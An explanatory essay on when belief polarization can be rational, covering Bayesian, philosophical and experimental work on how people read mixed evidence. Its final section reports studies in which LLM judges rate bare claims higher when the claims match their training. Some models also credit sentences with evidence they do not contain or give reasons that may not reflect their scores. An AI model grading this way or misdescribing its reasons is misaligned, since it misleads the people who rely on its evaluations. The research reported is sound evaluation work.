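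They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve experts. Suppose the death penalty's effect on murder can be very weak, weak, strong or very strong, and people call it a deterrent if the effect is strong or very strong. Alice gives these four possibilities probabilities of 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. A study finds the true strength 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Alice reads one study that finds a very weak effect and one that finds a very strong effect. The two middle possibilities now look unlikely, because both studies would have to be wrong if either were true. Alice is left mainly with the two extremes, and she started out thinking a very strong effect was six times as likely as a very weak one. Before reading the studies, she thought the death penalty was only four times as likely to be a deterrent as not. Her belief that it deters murder therefore rises from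 80% to 85%, while someone who started with the opposite views goes from 20% to 15%.

A single piece of evidence can also drive people further apart. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Batson, people read a story in which church leaders covered up a discovery that undermined the claim that Jesus was the son of God. Among those who took the story to be true, 11 believers became firmer in their faith and 8 nonbelievers became more skeptical. Jern and colleagues suggest that believers may have expected Christianity to face such challenges if it were true, while skeptics did not. With the probabilities the researchers choose, a believer's confidence rises from 82% to 87% and a skeptic's falls from 18% to 14%.

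Jern and colleagues argue that some changes of belief can't be made to look rational, even with this much freedom to choose. A gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favors red after every spin, whether it lands on red, black or green, is breaking the rules of probability whatever else they believe. But this argument covers only extreme cases, and a reader of two invented studies sees only one set of results, so we can't tell whether different results would have moved them the same way. Jern and colleagues accept this limit. They present their networks as explanations nobody has ruled out, and do not claim that people in these experiments actually reasoned this way.

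To check that they hadn't relied on a few odd examples, the researchers also filled in the three networks with random probabilities and gave two simulated people different starting beliefs. Across six sets of 20,000 trials, the two people's beliefs diverged in between 4.8% and 11.7% of trials. Divergence therefore doesn't require finely tuned probabilities, but we can't infer much from these rates about how often real disagreements work this way, since nobody knows how closely everyday questions resemble random networks. The count included changes as small as a thousandth of a percentage point, so many of the simulated people may have barely changed their beliefs.

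### When people ought to diverge

Nobody knows what the 1979 students assumed, so Jern and colleagues ran an experiment that supplied the assumptions. They asked 417 people on Mechanical Turk to diagnose a patient who had one of four made-up diseases, split evenly into two classes. A chart showed how common each disease was. Participants said which class they thought the patient's disease belonged to, saw two contradictory test results, and answered again.

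In one of the paper's illustrations, a doctor gives the diseases in one class probabilities of 40% and 25%, and those in the other 5% and 30%, and so is 65% confident of the first class. Each of two tests is right 70% of the time. If one names the 40% disease and the other names the 5% disease, the second is much more likely to be mistaken, and the doctor's confidence should rise to a little over 80%. If they instead name the 25% and 30% diseases, it should fall to 50%. In both cases, each class has one test result in its favor. A colleague whose probabilities are the mirror image of the doctor's should respond to the first pair of results by becoming surer of the other class.

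Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction more often than chance would explain, but many didn't. Before some participants answered again, Jern and colleagues asked them which test was more likely to be accurate. Of these, 43% became more certain when they should have, compared with 22% of a control group whose tests named only a class of disease. Among participants who saw the same tests but weren't asked that question, the most common response was to become less certain, at 40%.

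Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the experiment with 314 American adults and also measured how far people moved. Where Bayes' rule called for more certainty, 44.8% became more certain, compared with 30.5% of the control group, but the average change in certainty was about the same in both groups. An ideal reasoner who started at 65% would have reached about 83%, so people polarized less than they should have. They came much closer to the ideal when the evidence called for less certainty, and their confidence fell considerably.

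Gelpí and colleagues suggest that people can't keep enough possibilities in mind. They compared people's answers with computer models that track a limited number of candidate diseases, reweight them as test results come in, and drop those that fit badly. Models limited to two candidates at a time fit the answers best. A reasoner like this sometimes changes its beliefs too much and sometimes too little, but on average it changes them less than an ideal reasoner would.

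In a second experiment with 1,206 people, Gelpí and colleagues tried to give half of them a motive by telling them that one of the possible answers would mean a 5% increase in their own taxes. This had no significant effect on how people changed their minds, and models fitted worse when they included motivated reasoning. In an exploratory analysis of the group facing the tax, people who felt more personally affected shifted slightly toward the answer that would raise their taxes, which surprised the researchers. A hypothetical tax tied to an unfamiliar problem is a weak motive compared with lifelong party loyalty, so we can't conclude much about politics from this result.

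These experiments also change what we can infer from how rarely studies after 1979 found polarization. If people underreact to evidence even when it should make them more extreme, a group whose views stay the same may be reasoning well or may just be underreacting.

### Two people or two camps

A single pair of people drifting apart isn't much of a puzzle, but in most of these experiments, supporters as a group are supposed to have moved one way and opponents the other. In the chess game, there is no reason why people who already favored Smith should be more likely to think Smith is playing white. If that belief were unrelated to their first opinion, as many pairs would move together as apart.

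In *Apparent Bias*, the economists Benoît and Dubra (2019) distinguish pairwise from population polarization and argue that earlier Bayesian accounts explained only the first. Their main example is a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Plous on nuclear deterrence. All the participants read about a real false alarm that put American forces on heightened alert for three minutes before officials realized the mistake. Afterward, people who thought deterrence made the United States safer and people who thought it made the country less safe were both more convinced of their own view.

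The article is good news for people who care most about whether safeguards catch mistakes, and bad news for people who care most about whether the main system makes them. Most participants knew about the incident before the experiment. Benoît and Dubra argue that those who cared about safeguards had already found it reassuring and become supporters, while those who cared about the main system had found it alarming and become opponents. More evidence of the same kind should push each camp further in the same direction.

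In one worked example, everyone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the death penalty deters murder, but they differ about why places adopt it. If places adopt it because murder is about to rise, the murder rate would have gone up in 80% of them anyway, so a study that finds a rise in one place and a fall in another is weak evidence for deterrence. If places adopt it for unrelated political reasons, murder would have gone up in only 10% of them, and the same study is weak evidence against deterrence. After one such study, a person who gave the first explanation a 17.1% chance puts the chance of deterrence at 50.1%, and a person who gave it a 1.3% chance puts it at 47.9%. After a second study with the same result, they are at 53.0% and 46.2%. Everyone who was above 48.5% before the second study moves up, and everyone who was below it moves down.

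In a contrasting case, people form their first opinions from evidence that means the same thing to everyone, and only later see evidence whose meaning is disputed. Some pairs still diverge, but two-thirds of the people at 67% move up, as do two-thirds of those at 33%, so the two groups don't separate overall. Benoît and Dubra prove that people who have all seen the same earlier evidence will split cleanly into those whose confidence rises and those whose confidence falls only under two conditions. The new evidence must favor opposite sides depending on the answer to some side question, and the old evidence must have depended on that question in a similar way.

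Plous asked people whether breakdowns or safeguards were more significant, and their answers matched the direction in which their views had shifted. He took this to suggest that people adopt whichever standard protects their existing view, whereas Benoît and Dubra think the standard came first and produced the view. A single session can't show which is right, because people arrive with both the view and the standard. An experimenter would have to measure, or better still assign, people's standards before they form an opinion.

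The two theories make different predictions about unfamiliar evidence. If people bend evidence to suit their views, they should do it with any mixed evidence. If earlier evidence sorted them into camps, a new kind of argument should move some people up and some down in both camps. *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* (Benoît and Dubra, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, cites supporting evidence from Miller and colleagues, who found no polarization on affirmative action when the arguments seemed unfamiliar to participants. This support is weak, because Miller and colleagues' before-and-after comparison showed no polarization on the death penalty either. Benoît and Dubra also predict that people with strong opinions will polarize most. Plous's results agree, but Kuhn and Lao found that strength of opinion made no difference.

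Outside the laboratory, the opinions of opposing groups seem mostly to move in the same direction. Gerber and Green looked at yearly approval ratings of American presidents from 1953 to 1988. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about nearly every president, but the yearly changes in their ratings had a correlation of 0.77. Bad news for a president's party lowered his approval among its supporters about as much as among independents. Yearly averages could miss a split that lasted only a few weeks, and the data end before the more divided politics of recent decades.

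### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

All of these models assume that a reader takes in the whole study. In practice, readers decide how long to look for flaws, and Taber and Lodge found that the people with the strongest views spent longer on arguments they disagreed with. The philosopher Kelly (2008) argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* that beliefs people reach in this way can be reasonable.

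Kelly first describes a way of thinking that he considers plainly unreasonable, which he calls Kripkean dogmatism after a paradox described by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who believes that the death penalty deters murder can infer that any evidence against this must be misleading, and it seems sensible to ignore misleading evidence. The inference fails because the new evidence may remove the justification for the original belief. This way of thinking also makes people's beliefs depend on luck, since a dogmatist who consults two equally reliable authorities who disagree will believe whichever one they happened to consult first.

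Kelly points out that people in these experiments pay more attention to unwelcome evidence than to welcome evidence. He compares two ways in which Cebes, a character in Plato, might reject Socrates' argument that the soul is immortal. In one, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake. In the other, his disbelief makes him read the argument so closely that he discovers a real ambiguity in it. Only the second Cebes has a good reason to reject the argument, because the ambiguity would be just as real if a believer had found it.

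The same applies to explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbor. A supporter expected this and looks no further. An opponent looks for other explanations and may find a good one, such as a difference in policing. Kelly argues that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which alternatives a person is aware of. An opponent who has found a plausible alternative should therefore give the murder rates less weight than the supporter does. Scientists do something similar when they put most of their effort into results their theory can't explain, and few people call that unreasonable.

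One objection is that this makes beliefs depend on the order in which evidence arrives. A person who sees a favorable study first becomes a supporter, looks for holes in the next study, and ends up with a different view from someone who read the same two studies in reverse. Kelly replies that these two people have the same data but not the same evidence, because each has thought of different flaws and explanations, and those count as evidence too. Anyone who had the same data and the same thoughts should reach the same conclusion, whatever the order. But a coin flip over which study to read first could still decide what a person ends up believing. Kelly admits this and isn't convinced that it makes the belief unreasonable.

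Other philosophers have asked when unequal scrutiny becomes a fault. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) objects that Kelly makes the practice look good by comparing it with dogmatism, which is worse than almost any alternative. A footnote in *Conservative Treatment of Evidence* allows people to spend more effort on unwelcome evidence as long as they apply the same standards to everything they examine. By that test, a reader may check only the unwelcome study for a control group, but may not treat a missing control group as a fatal flaw in one study and a minor one in the other. McWilliams (2021), in *Evidentialism and belief polarization*, discusses Kelly's claim that these habits leave a person's beliefs justified. The difficulty is that, on Kelly's view, evidence a person doesn't have can't count against their beliefs, even if they don't have it because they never looked.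 That includes objections they would have found by thinking longer about the agreeable study.

Kelly concedes that people who know they look harder at unwelcome evidence should become less confident of the views that have benefited, because they know which way their collection of flaws and explanations is likely to be skewed. He compares a reader who is unaware of this habit to someone whose only source of information about a man called Leopold is an acquaintance who passes on the bad news and holds back the good. That person can reasonably think badly of Leopold until they learn what the acquaintance has been doing, but then they have to adjust their opinion.

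A rough example shows the size of this adjustment. Suppose half of all studies have a serious flaw, which a careful search finds 80% of the time and a quick glance finds 20% of the time. A study the reader disagrees with that passes a careful search has a 17% chance of being flawed, compared with 44% for a study the reader agrees with that passes only a glance. Leaving aside what the results themselves suggest, the reader should trust the study they disagree with more.

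## Can it be rational to expect one's own leaning to grow?

People who know that they look harder for flaws in unwelcome studies can predict that, after another year of reading, they will probably be surer of what they already think. On the standard Bayesian view, such a prediction usually means that something has gone wrong. If they have good reason to expect more confidence later, they should be more confident now, and if they don't, they should correct for the habit. Some economists and philosophers think this view is too strict, because people forget details and can't always tell how strong a piece of evidence is.

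### The martingale property

The standard view rests on the martingale property, that today's probability should equal the average one expects to hold later. The philosopher Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, illustrates it with a coin that is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who thinks these equally likely gives heads a 60% chance on the next toss. If the coin lands heads, their probability that it is fair falls from 1/2 to 5/12, or about 42%. If it lands tails, it rises to 5/8, or 62.5%. Weighted by the chance of each result, the average is where they started:

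0.6 × 5/12 + 0.4 × 5/8 = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5

The property restricts only the average change in a belief, so the belief can still be more likely to rise than to fall. Someone who is 90% sure their keys are in a drawer will probably be surer after opening it. But a 90% chance of rising to 100% and a 10% chance of dropping to zero average out to 90%, the confidence they started with.

Two people can therefore move apart without breaking the rule. In Jern and colleagues' death-penalty example, Alice went from 80% to 88% confident of deterrence after reading one study on each side, but she didn't know beforehand that she would get one of each. The example's probabilities imply a 30% chance that both studies will support her view, raising her confidence to 96%, a 40% chance of a mixed pair, and a 30% chance that both will oppose it, lowering her confidence to 54%. Weighted by those chances, the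 average is 80%, which is where she started. An experimenter who has already picked a mixed pair can foresee that Alice will become surer, but Alice can't. If she knew that the experimenter always hands out one study of each kind, she would learn nothing from getting one of each.

Dorst (2023) argues from everyday cases in *Rational Polarization* that real people can often predict which way their opinions will move. Someone who decides to read only the most alarming climate reports can expect to raise their estimate of future extreme weather. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford and had no opinion on whether statements true by definition form a distinct class. Most Oxford students thought they did, while most Harvard students thought they didn't. Cohen could predict his future opinion from his choice of university, though the choice was no evidence about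 the question.

Dorst also gives a more formal argument. Nathan has no political views yet. He is 50% confident that abortion is wrong and 50% confident that guns increase safety, and sees no connection between them. So he is 50% confident that the claims are either both true or both false. But he knows that most people who take up politics accept both or reject both. Suppose he sees a 40% chance that he will become 70% confident that both are true, and a 40% chance that he will become 70% confident that both are false. Then he should expect his later confidence that the claims are either both true or both false to be, on average, at least 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

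Nathan could escape this argument by linking the claims from the start, since a party that is right about abortion may be likelier to be right about guns. Dorst answers with a measure of linkage called covariance. Under the martingale property, Nathan's covariance for the two claims today must equal the average covariance he expects to have later, plus the covariance between his two later opinions. Dorst assumes that the average later covariance won't be smaller than today's and that the covariance between the later opinions is above zero, so their sum is larger than today's covariance. The first assumption is questionable because covariance also shrinks as people make up their minds, and it is zero for someone who is certain about both claims. If Nathan links the claims from the start, he can expect his covariance to fall for that reason alone. The argument does work against the original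 Nathan, who saw no link.

### Counting an ambiguous signal twice

Beliefs may drift predictably because people count their prior twice, like the reader who marked down a study because its source now looked poor. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models someone who receives a series of signals about which of two claims is true. Some signals clearly favor one claim. Others are ambiguous and turn up equally often whichever claim is true, so their likelihood ratio is 1. The person interprets each ambiguous signal as support for the claim they currently favor, remembers only that interpretation, and updates as if the signal had been clear.

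Suppose clear signals are right 60% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Someone who starts out 60% confident, at odds of 1.5 to 1, receives five ambiguous signals in a row. They should stay at 60%. Instead they multiply their odds by 1.5 five times:

1.5 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 11.4, or about 92%

Their confidence goes from 60% to 69%, 77%, 84%, 88% and 92%. Someone who started at 40% would fall to 8% after the same five signals. Reading the first signal as favorable is a reasonable guess, since there is a 52% chance that the underlying signal was favorable. The mistake is to treat that guess as certain. Anyone who knew they did this could predict the rise before the signals arrived.

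Rabin and Schrag (1999) had already modeled a person who has a fixed probability of misreading any signal that contradicts their current belief. According to Fryer and colleagues, such a person can settle on the wrong answer if the misreadings are frequent enough, but the earlier model doesn't explain why the misreadings happen, which limited memory can explain.

In one of Fryer and colleagues' examples, two people start out 75% and 25% confident in a claim and see the same twelve signals. Three clearly favor the claim, two clearly oppose it, five are ambiguous and two are blank. Each clear signal has a likelihood ratio of 2, so both people should become a little more confident, ending at 86% and 40%. But they store the ambiguous signals as support for their own side, so they end at 99.5% and 2%. The order of the signals matters too. If the two opposing signals had come first, someone who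 began only slightly in favor would have switched sides and then read all the ambiguous signals as evidence against the claim.

More evidence doesn't necessarily correct this. An ordinary Bayesian would eventually reach the truth. But if clear signals are right two-thirds of the time and more than a quarter of signals are ambiguous, two double counters who start on opposite sides may each become certain of their own side. This becomes more likely as the share of ambiguous signals grows.

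Fryer and colleagues nevertheless show that the habit can be close to optimal. Their example is a parent who must repeatedly decide whether to step in and learns only years later which decisions were right. The parent remembers each decision but not how doubtful the case was. If the parent cares mainly about getting the next few decisions right, or starts out almost certain, interpreting each doubtful case according to their existing belief is close to optimal. A patient parent does better by interpreting doubtful cases at random for a while, so that the false memories cancel out, and then following their belief.

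This defense holds only if the parent has to remember a case the way they acted on it. A parent who could step in and still remember that the case was a toss-up would act just as well and learn more.

Fryer and colleagues also ran an experiment with 608 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person read six summaries of research on whether human activity causes rising temperatures, and six on whether the death penalty deters murder. They rated what each summary showed, on a scale from −8 to 8, and gave their own belief on a similar scale before and after each set. Their ratings leaned slightly toward their prior beliefs, by 0.05 to 0.13 points for each extra point of prior belief. This lean by itself is compatible with Bayes' rule.

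The evidence that people polarized is weaker than the paper's headline figure of more than half makes it seem. That figure counts anyone who moved further from the average belief on at least one of the two topics. On each topic separately, 33% did. Because the summaries were close to neutral overall, moving away from the middle of the scale is a better sign of double counting. On that measure, 23% moved away on climate change and 31% on the death penalty. Everyone read the summaries, so nobody knows how many would have moved that far just by answering twice. Beliefs became significantly more spread out on climate change but not on the death penalty. Even that increase is hard to interpret, because 541 of the 608 people started at or above the midpoint on climate change, and the spread could have grown because some believers became less sure.

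One pattern fits neither this model nor Rabin and Schrag's. People's priors seemed to affect how they read summaries that agreed with those priors more than how they read summaries that didn't. Fryer and colleagues warn that they may have had too few people to be sure.

### Searching for a missing word

Someone who double counts evidence ends up less accurate than someone who kept better records. Dorst makes the bolder claim that a person can expect to drift even though each step should make them more accurate. His argument depends on a stricter sense of "ambiguous", in which even a rational person should be unsure what it is rational to conclude from the evidence. Fryer and colleagues' ambiguous signals, by contrast, have a known weight of zero.

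His main example is a word puzzle. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether she can fill the blanks in a string of letters to make an English word. For example, P_A_ET has a solution, "planet", and P_G_ER has none. She gets a string with a solution if a fair coin lands heads, and one without if it lands tails. Her confidence that there is a word therefore equals her confidence that the coin landed heads, and it starts at 50%.

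If Haley finds a word, she knows the string has a solution. If she doesn't, there may be no word, or she may have missed an obvious one. Someone who fails to solve _E_RT and then hears "heart" may feel that they should have seen it. Dorst supposes that strings with a solution look more like words, and that a rational person responds to this look without being certain whether a string has it. The table compares his model with the standard Bayesian one, in which Haley learns only whether she found a word. In both, she finds half of the words that exist.

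| What happens | Chance | Confidence in heads, standard model | Confidence in heads, Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and Haley finds it | 1/4 | 100% | 100% |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 33% | 67% |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

In Dorst's model, Haley is never less accurate than in the standard one, and she is more accurate when she misses a word. So she should update his way if she has the choice, even though she expects it to raise her confidence in heads by eight points on average. Dorst proves that this can happen only with ambiguous evidence. If rational people could always be sure which opinion was rational, any update they should expect to improve all their decisions would satisfy the martingale property.

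Over many searches, an average rise of eight points per search can add up to a confident prediction. Suppose Haley does 100 searches, each with its own coin. At first she is about 50% confident that more than half the coins will land heads. In a typical run, she ends up certain of heads on 25 coins, 67% confident on another 25, and 33% confident on the remaining 50. As she could have predicted from the start, she then expects about 58 heads and is about 97% confident that there were more than 50.

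This creates a problem for Dorst's own standard. If Haley gives a claim a 50% chance today but is nearly sure that she will become nearly certain of it, she must think there is almost a 50% chance that she will end up nearly certain of something false, so she can't expect the change to make her more accurate. Dorst proves that at least one of the steps leading to that near-certainty must then also fail the standard.

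Dorst responds by relaxing the test. A step now counts as rational if Haley expects it to help with the question she cares about, how the searches and coins turned out, even if she forgets other things. After each search she forgets the letters. She can no longer wonder whether they justified a confidence of 67% or 33%, so she keeps whichever figure she had, and the next search is again worth doing. Every step passes the relaxed test, though the whole series leaves her with opinions she wouldn't have chosen. Dorst accepts that some readers will reject this change. He also suspects that the long-run drift would disappear if each step had to improve Haley's opinions about which opinions are rational, as well as her opinions about the coins. Forgetting therefore matters almost as much here as it did for the parent.

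To test whether ambiguous evidence shifts people's confidence, Dorst recruited 250 people online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Some did word searches that contained a word if a coin had landed heads, and others did searches that contained one if it had landed tails. Afterward, the first group was on average 57.7% confident in heads and the second 36.3%, a gap of 21 points. Two comparison groups saw a marble drawn from an urn that held either one black and one colored marble or two colored ones. A black marble showed which urn it was, while a colored one was weak evidence with a known weight. The gap between these groups was only 6.5 points, so weak evidence alone doesn't explain most of the effect.

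The experiment gives less support to the claim that the drift was rational. In Dorst's model, people who miss a word should be 67% confident that there was one, while people who had no word to find should be 33% confident. Among participants who said they had found nothing, the averages were 42% and 39%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. When Dorst looked at everyone who was less than 100% confident that there was a word, the averages were 52% and 45%. That difference was statistically significant, but he hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

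A simpler explanation is that people gave too little weight to failing to find a word. When there was no word, the group for whom a word meant heads stayed at 48% confidence in heads, although it should have fallen to 33% under both models. Dorst also notes that the results show only that he could predict how participants' confidence would shift, not that they could predict it themselves.

### Searching for a flaw

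Looking for a flaw in a study resembles looking for a missing word. Kelly held that people who know they scrutinize studies unequally must correct for it. Dorst disagrees because he thinks finding no flaw is ambiguous evidence. The study may be sound, or the reader may have missed a flaw they should have noticed. He says in MIT News' *How do reasonable people disagree* that finding a flaw, by contrast, "gives you clear evidence that undermines the study."

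The effect of one study is small. In an example from Dorst, a reader is 25% confident that guns increase safety and examines a study suggesting that they do. The study has an even chance of containing a flaw, and the reader finds half of all flaws. Their confidence should be 20% if they find a flaw, about 23% if they miss one, and about 27% if there is none. The average is 24.2%, so they can expect their confidence to fall by a little under one percentage point. A reader who believes that guns increase safety and examines a study suggesting that they don't can expect their confidence to rise.

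This still doesn't explain why the reader should choose to examine the unwelcome study. Dorst argues that people are better at finding flaws in arguments against their own views, because they learn how to answer critics of a view as they become convinced of it. They can therefore expect to gain more accuracy by examining the unwelcome study, where they are more likely to find a flaw. He simulated two groups, each better at finding flaws in studies on a different side. Members always examined the study that they expected to make them most accurate, and the groups moved steadily apart. If the members had been choosing a policy for life, they would have expected to do better by examining both sides equally.

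The argument holds only if the reader is better at criticizing the other side. A reader equally good at finding flaws in both studies would not have this reason to examine only one.

Dorst extends the idea to people who read one side's arguments. Writers make the evidence for their own position easy to recognize, and a bad argument is often harder to identify than a good one. For example, the argument "Every weekend, Jack has a gun; it was Monday, so he didn't have one" is invalid because Jack may also carry a gun on weekdays, but a hurried reader may not notice. Such a reader would give good arguments most of the credit they deserve but subtract too little for bad ones, and so would drift toward whichever side they read. More careful reading reduces this drift and can reverse it.

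### What Haley observes

The LessWrong post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* objects that the drift appears only because Dorst never specifies what Haley observes. If strings look like words exactly when there is a word, she knows the answer once she notices that a string looks like one. If she has only an impression, she can consider how often she gets it when there is a word and when there isn't, and update on that.

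Suppose a string seems word-like to Haley two-thirds of the time when she has missed a word, and one-third of the time when there is none. After an unsuccessful search, she should be 50% confident in heads if the string seems word-like and 20% confident if it doesn't. Her average confidence in heads, including the times she finds a word, is then exactly 50%, so there is no drift.

Dorst anticipates this reply. It assumes that Haley can always tell which impression she had and what it should have led her to think, and he denies that rational people always can. He argues that a person can respond to a subtle cue without being sure they are doing so, just as someone can be humble without knowing it. If he is right, listing finer and finer observations won't help, because Haley may be unsure which one she has made.

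A commenter on the post tries to show that such a person would lose money. Someone buys a bet on heads from Haley for 50 cents and arranges to buy a bet on tails after her search. Each bet pays a dollar if it wins. If she expects to be 52% confident in heads by then, the second bet should cost 48 cents, so the buyer pays 98 cents in total for a guaranteed dollar.

This doesn't quite work, because 48 cents is only an average price. With the figures in the table, Haley would sell the bet on tails for 67 cents if there is no word, 33 cents if she misses one, and nothing if she finds one. The buyer therefore loses 17 cents when the coin lands tails and gains 17 or 50 cents when it lands heads. The buyer isn't sure to profit but gains an average of 8 cents a round, and Haley can work this out before she starts. Dorst's proof that nobody can exploit her covers only bets whose terms stay fixed,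 not bets priced by her own later opinion. She can protect herself by refusing to trade at that price, but then she is deciding in advance not to act on an opinion that she supposedly has every reason to want.

The two sides disagree less about how people behave than about whether to call that behavior rational. The post accepts that people may drift in this way, since nobody can track probabilities for everything they might observe, but it counts the drift as a failure of rationality.

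### Readers who distrust the source

A reader's beliefs can also drift in a way that others can predict but the reader can't. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) describes someone who is told how a source works but only partly believes it. The person assigns probability τ (their trust) to signals coming from the process the source describes, and the remaining probability to some other process they have in mind. They then apply Bayes' rule to the mixture. An unexpected message lowers their trust in the source, much as a request for money from a distant acquaintance suggests a scam, while the same request from a relative suggests the relative is in trouble.

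Suppose studies are right 80% of the time, but a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that any given study is no better than a coin flip. The reader therefore treats each study as if it were right 65% of the time. If they start out 90% confident in a claim, they move to 94% after a study that supports it and 83% after one that opposes it. They expect these results to average 90%, but supportive studies arrive more often than they expect, so the actual average is 91.4%. A reader who starts at 10% moves to 8.6% on average. Noor and Yang call this confirmatory updating. It arises when the evidence is more accurate than the reader thinks, whichever claim is true. The Martingale Score, which compares a model's changes of belief with its starting beliefs, would count this as entrenchment, even though each reader follows Bayes' rule and expects no drift.

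Noor and Yang define confirmatory reading separately for mixed evidence. A person shows it in favor of a claim if two contradictory signals from the same kind of source leave them more confident of the claim. This happens when the person thinks a contradictory pair is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Contradictions are most common when each signal is about equally likely to point either way, so the person must expect signals to be less one-sided if the claim is true than if it is false.

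A suspicion of bias can have that effect. Suppose the reader thinks that the untrustworthy half of minimum-wage studies find job losses only 20% of the time, whether or not minimum wages cause them. A study then has a 50% chance of finding losses if minimum wages do cause them, and a 20% chance if they don't. Together, one study that finds losses and one that doesn't have a likelihood ratio of (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.8), or about 1.6, which raises the reader's confidence in losses from 80% to 86%. A doubter with the opposite suspicion goes from 20% confidence in losses to 14%. If both had the same suspicion, the two studies would move them in the same direction. Noor and Yang conclude that contradictory evidence can confirm both sides only if people's suspicions depend on what they already believe.

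### Which kinds of drift are mistakes

Neither of these suspicious readers makes an arithmetic error, and neither can expect their own leaning to drift. They may still be wrong to be suspicious, particularly if being on one side is their only reason to think that studies are slanted against it.

Double counting produces a mistaken belief on every account. Someone who goes from 60% to 92% confidence after five worthless signals is too confident, even if limited memory left them no better way to make quick decisions. Limited memory is a weaker excuse for a reader who still has the evidence available, including a language model with the documents in its prompt. Dorst agrees with his critics that people shouldn't expect their beliefs to drift when they can tell exactly what their evidence is worth.

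The dispute is about people who can't tell. Even if their drift is rational, the resulting opinion can be unreliable. After 100 searches, Haley will almost always be confident that most of the coins landed heads, but she will be right only about half the time.

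## Do language models rate an argument higher when they agree with its conclusion?

Language models tend to rate an argument higher when they agree with its conclusion, at least in the tests so far, which mostly used small or older models. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models rate how persuasive texts were. One-sentence claims that matched a model's training often got high scores, even though they contained no argument. This looks much like biased assimilation in people. It matters in practice because companies use LLM judges to grade texts, moderate content and evaluate other models.

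### Claims with no argument

The simplest version of the test compares a claim with its negation, such as "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19". Neither sentence includes a supporting reason, and human raters gave both a 1, the lowest score on a seven-point scale. A language model gave the first a 1 and the second a 6, with the explanation that the second relied on evidence and scientific consensus.

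The 1 for the bleach cure was correct, so the mistake was the 6 for the sentence that merely denies it. Developers train models not to praise dangerous content, which could explain the low score but not the high one.

Zahraei and colleagues measured the gap by subtracting the original claim's score from the negation's score. On harmful claims, with the first of four instructions, the average gap ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at 1.6. Tulu 3 had the largest gaps, about 3.4 points on misinformation, which is more than half the 6-point maximum on a scale of 1 to 7. Every model scored the negation higher on both harmful claims and misinformation.

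The full collection has 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, some harmful, some false and some matters of opinion. It includes both well-developed arguments and bare assertions. A bare assertion that fit a model's training could get a 6 or 7 while a well-made argument for the other side got a 1 or 2.

Telling the models to judge only the rhetoric, whether or not they agreed, didn't remove the gap. The instructions probably had little effect either way. Zahraei and colleagues report that the instructions widened the gap in 35% to 43% of conditions, but an instruction with no effect would appear to widen it about half the time by chance. In the final version of Tulu 3, the gap on misinformation was between 3.0 and 3.4 points under all four instructions.

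Some of the instructions also asked for an explanation. Zahraei and colleagues read the explanations that eight models gave for scoring a bare claim at 5 or higher. In 1% of these cases, the model credited the sentence with specific evidence it didn't contain. For example, one model praised "Vaccines do not cause autism" for citing studies by the National Academy of Sciences. In another 11%, the model referred vaguely to experts or a consensus. In the remaining 88%, it acknowledged that the claim had no support and gave it a high score anyway. One model gave a 6 to the claim that you can't tell people's sexual orientation from how they look or act, explaining that it was a generally accepted truth.

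The models identified the flaw in the claim they agreed with, but it barely affected the score. This is harder to defend than the extra scrutiny that Taber and Lodge's students gave to unwelcome arguments, because that scrutiny could turn up real flaws. The models' written explanations may not describe what actually produced the scores, but they at least show that the models could tell when evidence was missing.

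### Documents, essays and debates

Zahraei and colleagues then tried three other tasks on seven models, using 100 false claims and 100 harmful stereotypes. In the fact-checking task, the model judged a claim after receiving an authoritative-looking document that supported it. In the essay task, it graded well-written essays that had the same structure but reached different conclusions. In the debate task, it scored two speeches with the same structure, one for the true side and one for the false. The researchers swapped the speakers' positions to check that the order didn't explain the scores.

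Results for four of the models are below. The fact-checking figures are for false claims, and the other two columns are for harmful stereotypes.

| Model | Sided with its training against the document | Points lost by a good essay with a harmful conclusion | Extra points for the true side of a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
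| OLMo-3-7B | 19% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The ranking of the models changes from task to task. Llama almost always overrode the document but hardly penalized the essays, while GPT-4o mini usually accepted the document and penalized the essays heavily. The different claims in the columns may explain part of this. Still, a model that grades essays fairly may not be as fair in other tasks.

Like the instructions, asking for written reasoning increased the gap in fewer than half of conditions (40%). But the increase was very large in one case. When OLMo judged debates about harmful stereotypes, its preference for the true side grew from 0.4 points to 2.9. Its reasoning cited factual accuracy instead of how the speakers had argued. Writing out its reasons may have given the model more opportunity to bring in its beliefs about the subject.

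Language models have a similar problem with logic puzzles. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that reasoned step by step often made the same mistakes as models that answered directly. They accepted an invalid argument because its conclusion, that no birds are cows, was obviously true.

### Are the models just tracking the truth?

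One defense of rating an argument lower because of its conclusion is that the conclusion may be false, as with the claim that bleach cures COVID-19. Most people want a grader to prefer true statements to false ones, and a Bayesian reader can fairly rate a surprising study lower than an expected one.

This doesn't work for bare claims. Readers can discount a surprising study because its result might be wrong, but a bare claim reports no result to discount. Being true also doesn't make a claim persuasive. Telling people that bleach is useless against COVID-19 won't change the minds of those who already know it, and it gives those who believe in the cure no reason to stop.

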